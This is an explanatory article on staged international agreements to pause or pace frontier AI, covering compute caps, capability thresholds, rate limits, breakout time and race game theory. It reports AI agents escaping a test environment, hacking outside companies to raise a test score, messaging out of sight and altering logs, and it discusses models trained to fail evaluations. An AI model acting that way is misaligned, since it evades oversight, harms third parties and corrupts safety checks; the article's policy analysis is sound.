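# Staged international agreements to pause AI development, and the states that do not join

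## What a staged pause agreement is

A staged pause agreement is a step-by-step plan to stop or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. In most versions, companies first make promises, then national law holds every company in a country to similar limits, and finally states agree on limits among themselves. Each step prepares for the next by adding parties or strengthening the commitment. As of early December 2026, no such agreement is in force. Several plans exist and some individual companies have made promises, but people have long disagreed about whether the last step is possible.

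### Frontier AI and the few who build it

The plans deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In March 2023 the frontier was GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, which later models have since overtaken. A program that only finds tumours in scans is not frontier AI, however well it does that.

A company trains a frontier model by using software to adjust an enormous set of numerical parameters repeatedly until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, says most researchers regard this total as a good proxy for a model's power (*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, 2023). The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion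 trillion operations, as one of its thresholds. Training on that scale requires AI chips, which are processors that do many operations in parallel, and developers run tens of thousands of them in data centres.

Few organisations can pay to develop frontier AI models, and the supply chain for the chips is highly centralised, as PauseAI points out. Most of the leading developers are American. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models with which the United States competes against China. Chinese companies are the main competition. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes them as closing the gap. A limit on a few companies in two countries would therefore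 cover most frontier development. This concentration makes a pause conceivable, but it also means that a single country that did not join could undermine it.

### Pause, pacing, halt, ban

People use the word "pause" for several different things. Strictly, a pause is a temporary stop to specified AI development, after which developers expect to resume. The best-known example is the six-month pause that a 2023 open letter requested.

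Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, states explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a concrete case from 30 November: Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones.

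An indefinite halt has no end date. PauseAI, despite its name, asks for something close to this. The group would ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until someone can guarantee their safety. It says nobody should ever train them if alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend, proves unsolvable.

A ban on particular uses of AI does not restrict AI development. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations at Deakin University, proposes such a ban in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. It would require a human to authorise any use of lethal force.

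Supporters of a slowdown disagree sharply over which of these they want. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September proposal as an offer to slow to 50 km/h. After the 14-day promise, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised that to 85 km/h. His own advice is "You need to stop the car!" He supposes that, once AI research is largely automated, six more generations of models might bring AI to the level he fears, in which case waiting 14 days per generation would add twelve weeks. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and a small first step.

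### Three levels, and the state that stays out

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes how pacing could become a rule, starting with the companies. They would first have to agree on what counts as paced development, which they might measure by what models can do, by computing power, or by how a company divides its resources between serving current models and building new ones. They would then need a way to check compliance, perhaps through independent evaluators who work inside each company. Next, a government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation (antitrust law can forbid competitors to agree on holding back), write the industry's standard into law so that no company can defect, and then pursue the approach internationally. Amodei's three-step plan follows a similar progression.

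Planners begin with companies because a company can restrain itself without anyone else's consent, but this restraint achieves little. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is. They think a pause would mean something only if several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, halted on shared terms and could check one another's compliance. Inspection systems and trust took decades to build in earlier arms-control regimes, such as the one for the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

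So the easy steps achieve little by themselves, and the step that would achieve most is not yet feasible. A staged plan assumes that the early steps will produce what the later ones lack. Evaluators who learn to check one company's claims might later check a whole industry's, and their methods might eventually be used for a treaty. This assumption may not hold. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification nascent, and in September 2026 they saw little prospect that either President Trump or Congress would take up the national step in time.

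Suppose the United States and its allies agree to train no larger models for a year, but China does not sign and Chinese companies continue. By the end of the year, those companies may have the most capable systems in the world. The dangers that led the others to pause would remain, and they would come from developers who had promised nothing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States, and with better reason while American companies are ahead.

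### The 2023 letter

The modern debate starts in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field and the founder of the Quebec institute Mila, signed the letter (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The request did not cover other AI research or products already on the market, so it was narrower than its reputation suggests.

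The Future of Life Institute responded to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It also cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA over safety fears and then, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, worked out rules under which the research could continue. The comparison is a little generous because those scientists had stopped their own experiments, while most people who signed in 2023 were asking others to stop.

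More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. In The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, blamed intense competition and described "a race to the bottom". He still considered the letter a success because it brought the worry into the mainstream. Aguirre lists government actions from the twelve months after the letter: an American executive order on sharing safety tests, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the letter.

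Amodei also thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, but his reason is that nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine" for such research. His objection applies more to the letter's timing than to its purpose, because the letter also called for time to set up oversight, and the weakness of the models did not prevent that.

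### Why the idea returned in 2026

Two developments changed minds inside the companies. One was new evidence of the early stages of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

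By May 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. On a standard exercise in making a small training program run faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Humans still chose most of the problems, and the company said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. The slowest step also limits the whole process, and once Claude was writing most of the code, that step was human review.

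METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, followed in November with an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace is very uncertain, as different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. Even a modest feedback loop raises the stakes of a pause, because a developer that keeps working while others stop could gain more than the length of the pause suggests.

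The other development was an accident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No human had directed the attack. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Axios reports. METR investigated and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some models tried to delete or alter records of their actions.

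The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and paused part of its frontier development. Anthropic and Meta reported escapes of their own. Amodei fears that more capable agents with the same degree of misalignment could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This is one executive's forecast, and the incident itself is stronger evidence, since it shows a leading developer losing control of its systems during a safety test.

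More than a thousand employees of AI companies had already asked governments for the means to slow down together when Amodei published his essay in September. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

### The case for slowing down, and the objections

The argument for slowing down is that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and says his company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Axios quotes both men. Amodei believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers even another year or two for that work. The benefit depends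 largely on whether they would make real progress in that time, which nobody can promise.

A pause would delay some of AI's benefits, and Amodei himself makes this point as strongly as any opponent. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness for which a cure came a few years later. Investors also have reasons to object, since Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Aguirre disputes that a pause would sacrifice so much, because he sees no reason to think that the benefits require vastly more powerful systems. He would put the money into narrower, controllable ones. He and Amodei disagree about how much medical progress depends on the most powerful systems, and neither offers a measurement.

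Other critics accept the danger but deny that anyone can stop. Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, argues that even a conditional and verified slowdown among the few actors at the frontier would fail, because each state would have to give up an advantage today on faith that its rivals were doing the same. He adds that data, algorithms and talent are harder to inspect than a centrifuge hall because they are spread across the world economy. He also points out that within a year of Washington restricting exports of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei. This example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because China was resisting a limit that others had imposed, whereas a treaty partner would have accepted the limit. His point about inspection is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic, which favours having the option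 of a pause, concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

The objection with the most political force is that a slowdown helps rivals. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson holds that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Trump and his allies also dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Amodei shares part of the worry, since he thinks that declining to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. But a lead over China does not protect against a system that its own developer cannot control, and Altman disagrees with the president on this point. He wrote in a post that no amount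 of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He also asked for the government's help with international coordination.

Beijing sees the same proposals as an attempt to hold China down. Its foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who say both camps in the American debate want to contain China's AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. Leicht and Singer doubt that China's refusal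 is permanent and think it may soften if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

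## What is limited, and what triggers the limit

An agreement to slow AI development needs a limit that outsiders can observe, since nobody can measure danger directly. Planners have proposed four kinds: a cap on training compute, a capability threshold that models may not cross, a limit on the rate of progress, and a minimum breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. All four are indirect measures of danger, so a developer can sometimes comply while the danger grows.

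### Caps on training compute

A compute cap prohibits any training run that uses more than a fixed number of operations. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to postpone superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), proposes that states prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

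An earlier draft treaty on a global compute cap had the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. States would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. The draft defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers commonly train large models in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a literal reading would have exempted much of the training the treaty was meant to stop.

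These ceilings are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the ceiling, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and they think setting the ceiling too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

A compute cap is attractive because large training runs need a great deal of hardware. An AI chip in the class of Nvidia's H100 performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that rate, 100,000 chips finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 29 days, while 1,000 chips take nearly 8 years.

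| Size of run | On 1,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9 years | 29 days |

So a developer could hardly hide a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a small building. A run that reaches the MIRI ceiling, in the middle row, would be easier to hide, because 1,000 chips could complete it in a month and a large data centre could do so in seven hours. Inspectors would therefore have to know where the chips are before a run starts, rather than wait for signs of a suspicious one.

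A fixed cap also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that requirement falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3). A developer with 1,000 chips could then do in a month what takes 100,000 chips a month today.

A threefold fall each year is close to the usual estimate. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. Given the study's uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months, the hundredfold fall would take between 2.8 and 7.8 years. Those figures describe the years up to 2023, when humans did nearly all the research. If help from AI doubled the threefold pace,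 the compute needed would fall ninefold a year, and the hundredfold fall would take only 2.1 years.

The parties could lower the cap as algorithms improve, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters of chips. The MIRI draft allows for such changes and also prohibits research into better algorithms. That ban would keep the cap effective for longer if it worked, but checking that nobody has found a better algorithm is much harder than counting chips.

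Distillation is a harder case for the cap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute, so its training run can stay well under the cap. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees a similar weakness in all limits on the resources that go into AI development. He thinks these limits are popular because they are easy to measure and accept, but that they are also fairly easy to game. For example, a company required to move chips from research to serving customers might count its own research agents as customers.

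### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, whatever resources went into it, so developers can't avoid it through distillation or a better algorithm. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, and a score above the threshold stops further development or release until the developer meets some condition. They might test whether an agent can complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers, with 80% reliability. Amodei's November proposal for legislation includes such thresholds. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the proposed law as blocking the training or deployment of models that pass a threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

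A difficulty is that models improve in jumps. METR rates models by how long a human programmer would need to do the hardest tasks the models can complete. The newsletter Understanding AI reports METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The estimate for the previous leader, released two months before Opus 4.6, was half as long.

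If an agreement had set the line at 8 hours, regulators would have seen one model safely below it at 6 hours and the next 50% above it. They would have learned about the second model only after training had finished, because evaluators need a model to test. They could still forbid its release, but someone could steal it or use it inside the company. To act earlier, they would have to set the line a full generation below the level that worries them, which requires predicting the size of the next jump.

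Companies can also manipulate the tests. A company that wants good publicity tunes its models to score well, but one that wants to stay under a legal limit could train a model to fail the tested tasks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would rather cap the compute that companies devote to AI research than rely on thresholds (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The choice depends partly on whether cheating on tests or cheating on a compute cap seems easier to catch, and there is little experience with either.

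### Limits on the rate of progress

A rate limit turns pacing into a binding rule. Leicht compares pacing to flattening the curve in an epidemic, because society faces the same changes but has longer to prepare for each. According to Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb recursive self-improvement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to filter data and make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, models would build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may be capable of this in the near future and that any company would be wrong to do it.

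Under his proposal, a company that developed a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, and Reuters connects the difference with pressure from investors. According to Parekh, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

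During the wait, staff continue their research with the previous model, so the company loses only the extra work that the new model would have done. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. The work done in 14 days with the old model would have taken 9.3 days with the new one, so each generation arrives less than five days late. With a 90-day wait, the delay would be 30 days. Häggström's figure of twelve weeks over six generations is therefore an upper bound, because it counts all 14 days each time. However, the delay grows as the models become better at research. If a new model tripled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would cause a delay of more than nine days.

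Lifland reports that, in a fuller model of AI progress, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by a median of about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to the rule throughout. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. All these medians come from very wide distributions.

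Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead without postponing the danger much.

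A waiting period is hard to apply to a company that improves its models in small steps. If only a "significantly" more capable model triggers the wait, the company can keep releasing small improvements and use each model to build the next. Counting every improvement would close that gap, but the company might then always be waiting. The exemption for safety work creates another gap, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably is safety work but also produces a better research assistant.

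### Whether anyone can measure the rate

A waiting period, once started, only requires keeping track of time, but a limit on the rate of AI progress, such as a rule that capabilities may not improve more than twice as fast as in the past, requires measuring that rate. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best available test of whether evaluators can make that measurement.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees inside the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with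 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR still settled on about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

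Suppose the law had forbidden a company to exceed twice the historical rate. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 contains 2, so even after eleven weeks inside the company, METR could not have told a court whether Anthropic had broken the law. It could have said that progress had probably accelerated. Measurements this imprecise might support a rule that applies at perhaps five times the old pace, but they cannot support one that depends on small differences in pace.

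The answer also depends heavily on what evaluators count. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, so a rule based on code would have suggested a much larger acceleration. Surveying staff is no better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on an employee survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

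### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suggests another way to choose a limit. Its negotiators considered how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the deal. They then restricted enrichment, stockpiles and centrifuges so that this breakout time would be at least a year.

The parties to an AI agreement would use the same reasoning to decide which models and how many chips to permit. A skilled and well-funded team starting from the permitted level should need at least a certain amount of time to reach a forbidden capability, such as full recursive self-improvement or the ability to help someone create a deadly new virus. A model that is harmless in itself can still be too close to a forbidden capability to be permitted.

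For a response to come in time, the breakout time B must be longer than D + R, where D is the time others need to detect a violation and R is the time they then need to respond. If inspectors need four months to notice and governments need six more to agree and act, a breakout time of nine months gives the cheater a month with the forbidden system before the response takes effect, while a breakout time of twelve months leaves two months to spare.

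Negotiators can adjust both how capable a violator's starting model would be and how fast the violator could improve on it. A pause that permits a strong model and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. This helps in bargaining because a party that refuses to give up its best model could accept tighter limits on hardware.

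AI differs from uranium in two ways. First, an AI model helps its owner build the next model, whereas enriched uranium does not help anyone build centrifuges, so AI progress may speed up as a state nears the limit. Second, engineers could calculate Iran's breakout time from the number of its centrifuges and the size of its stockpile, but nobody has an equivalent formula for AI. If negotiators calculated 24 months at the pace of 2024, and the true pace were anywhere in METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times that, the real breakout time would be between 8 and 18 months. The obvious remedy is to set a longer target. If progress is three times faster than estimated, a three-year target still leaves a year to act, while a one-year target leaves only four months, which is probably too short.

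A three-year breakout time may already be out of reach with today's best models. If full recursive self-improvement is only one or two years away at the current speed, no agreement that leaves those models and all existing chips in place can guarantee three years. The parties would have to cut their chip holdings sharply or delete their most capable models. Deletion could only set them back to the level of the best open-weight model, because anyone may have kept a copy of it. If a more efficient training method were then published, every party's breakout time would shrink at once, and the permitted level would have to fall again.

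Of the four limits, this one would probably require the leading developers to give up the most. It is also the only one that negotiators would base on how quickly inspectors and governments can act. Even a treaty with a plain compute cap would benefit from that calculation.

### Who decides that a limit applies

The parties can set a trigger in advance or leave it to someone's judgement at the time. The MIRI ceiling is set in advance at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the only question is whether a planned run exceeds it. Amodei's proposal combines the two approaches. His waiting period would start automatically when a company finished a significantly better model, but an agency could lengthen it, and the government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects officials to face contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.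 He still supports the power because he trusts companies less to weigh the risks of their own products.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that regulation can change the incentives. But he asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely (Amodei). The trigger for this conditional commitment is a change in Anthropic's own view.

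Agreeing on a number in advance does not remove the problem if the company takes the measurement itself. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

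METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in November that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. When the measurement is this uncertain, a company can honestly choose the reading that lets it continue. Rival states in an agreement would each have much stronger reasons to do the same.

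### Conditional and unconditional pauses

An unconditional pause begins on a set date, or applies above a set level of compute, regardless of test results. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked for this kind of pause. A conditional pause begins only when a model reaches a specified level of risk in an evaluation, and the developer may resume once it can show that the danger will not arise.

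Supporters of a conditional pause argue that stopping later gives safety researchers more capable models to study. They also expect this approach to attract more support, since nobody has to give up anything today and most people can accept that companies should not build a very dangerous system. Governments may also be willing to maintain a later pause for longer if evidence of danger accumulates as capabilities grow.

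An unconditional pause is simpler to explain and harder to manipulate than a conditional one. Under a conditional pause, a company can tune its models to the tests, dispute a borderline result, or train a dangerous model before anyone has evaluated it. Drafters can reduce that last risk by setting the trigger well below the level they consider dangerous, but the lower they set it, the more the proposal resembles an unconditional pause and the more opposition it will meet.

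Governments often take years to negotiate an arms-control treaty, so if they wait for a dangerous test result before they begin, AI models will have advanced further long before anyone signs. They could instead agree early on the trigger and its consequences, and start the pause only when the trigger is met. This is the best reply to the objection that a triggered pause would come too late, but it requires states to accept a future pause without knowing which of them will be ahead in AI when it starts.

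By late 2026, some advocates think a pause should no longer wait for conditions to be met. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations fail and China's leadership seems determined to race regardless, his plan is to resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

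## Game theory of an AI race

The incentives in an AI race depend mostly on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with losing. In July 2026, Axios called the race "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. If that is right, each party to a pause would want to break it even while the others kept it, so a treaty would need penalties for violations. But a state could also have reason to hold back as long as it trusts its rival to do the same, or even if its rival does not.

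### One example, three games

The prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment developed at the research organisation RAND in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Police hold two partners in crime separately, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

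The AI version below is a constructed example, and its numbers are not estimates. States A and B each choose to race or to pause. A catastrophe costs each side 100, whoever causes it. Otherwise, winning is worth +10 and losing −10. If both pause, each gets 0. Catastrophe has probability p if both race and q if only one does. When both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses from winning cancel out on average. The expected payoffs are:

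- for each side, if both race: −100p
- for a side that races alone: 10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q
- for a side that pauses while the other races: −10(1 − q) − 100q = −10 − 90q

Suppose first that the risks are low, with q = 5% and p = 10%. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| A races | 4.5, −14.5 | −10, −10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 4.5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −10 by racing and −14.5 by pausing. The same holds for B, so both race and get −10, although both would get 0 if they paused.

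Now raise the risks to q = 15% and p = 20%.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −23.5, −6.5 |
| A races | −6.5, −23.5 | −20, −20 |

A now does worse by racing alone than by pausing with B, so it pauses if it expects B to pause. It still races if it expects B to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each hunt a hare instead if they doubt the other. The game has two stable outcomes, a joint pause and a joint race, and both sides prefer the pause.

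Finally, keep q at 15% and let p rise to 30%, because two rivals in a hurry take more risks than one.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −23.5, −6.5 |
| A races | −6.5, −23.5 | −30, −30 |

Here pausing is best whatever the other side does. Joining a race would double the chance of catastrophe, which is worse than losing.

Two thresholds determine which game applies. A joint pause is stable when q is at least 1/11, or about 9%, because 10 − 110q is then zero or less. Racing is the best reply to racing when p is at most 0.1 + 0.9q, because −100p is then at least −10 − 90q. If q is 15%, the limit on p is 23.5%.

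*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, derives a general formula for the first threshold. A joint pause is stable once the probability of doom reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D the cost of doom. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10% probability of doom is enough, and at 99 times, 1% is enough. The cost of losing does not appear in the formula, so fear of a Chinese victory cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

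That fear still matters, because it raises the trust a state needs before it will pause. In the stag hunt above, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 35% likely to pause. If the penalty for losing were 50 instead of 10, A would need to be 77% sure. A state also needs more trust near the first threshold. At q = 10% and p = 12%, with the original penalty, the game is still a stag hunt, but A must be 87.5% sure that B will pause.

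### Assurance or enforcement

In the stag hunt, a treaty only has to let each side see that the other has paused, because neither then gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the treaty must also impose an expected penalty above 4.5, because B gains 4.5 by racing even when it knows that A has paused. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the penalty itself must exceed 9.

The two sides may also disagree about which game they are in. Suppose A believes the second table describes the race and B believes the first does. A would pause if B did, but B wants to race whatever A does, so A races too. Reassuring B doesn't help, because B isn't racing out of fear that A will cheat. A must either persuade B that the risk is higher than B thinks or penalize B for racing. A is in a worse position if it believes the third table and B knows this, because A will then pause whatever B does,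 and B can keep racing after A stops.

According to the LessWrong essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, which would just pass the example's first threshold if it applied to a lone racer. But neither man governs a state, and the US and Chinese governments have both dismissed such warnings.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues for a pact that works without trust. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and would instead make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". This approach suits the prisoner's dilemma and would also work in a stag hunt, so a government unsure which game it is in might reasonably prefer a treaty with penalties, if it can get one.

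### Formal models of the race

Researchers have built more detailed models, whose results depend heavily on the choices available to the players. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. It succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

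When μ = 2, differences in skill can outweigh anything a team gains by dropping precautions, and the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

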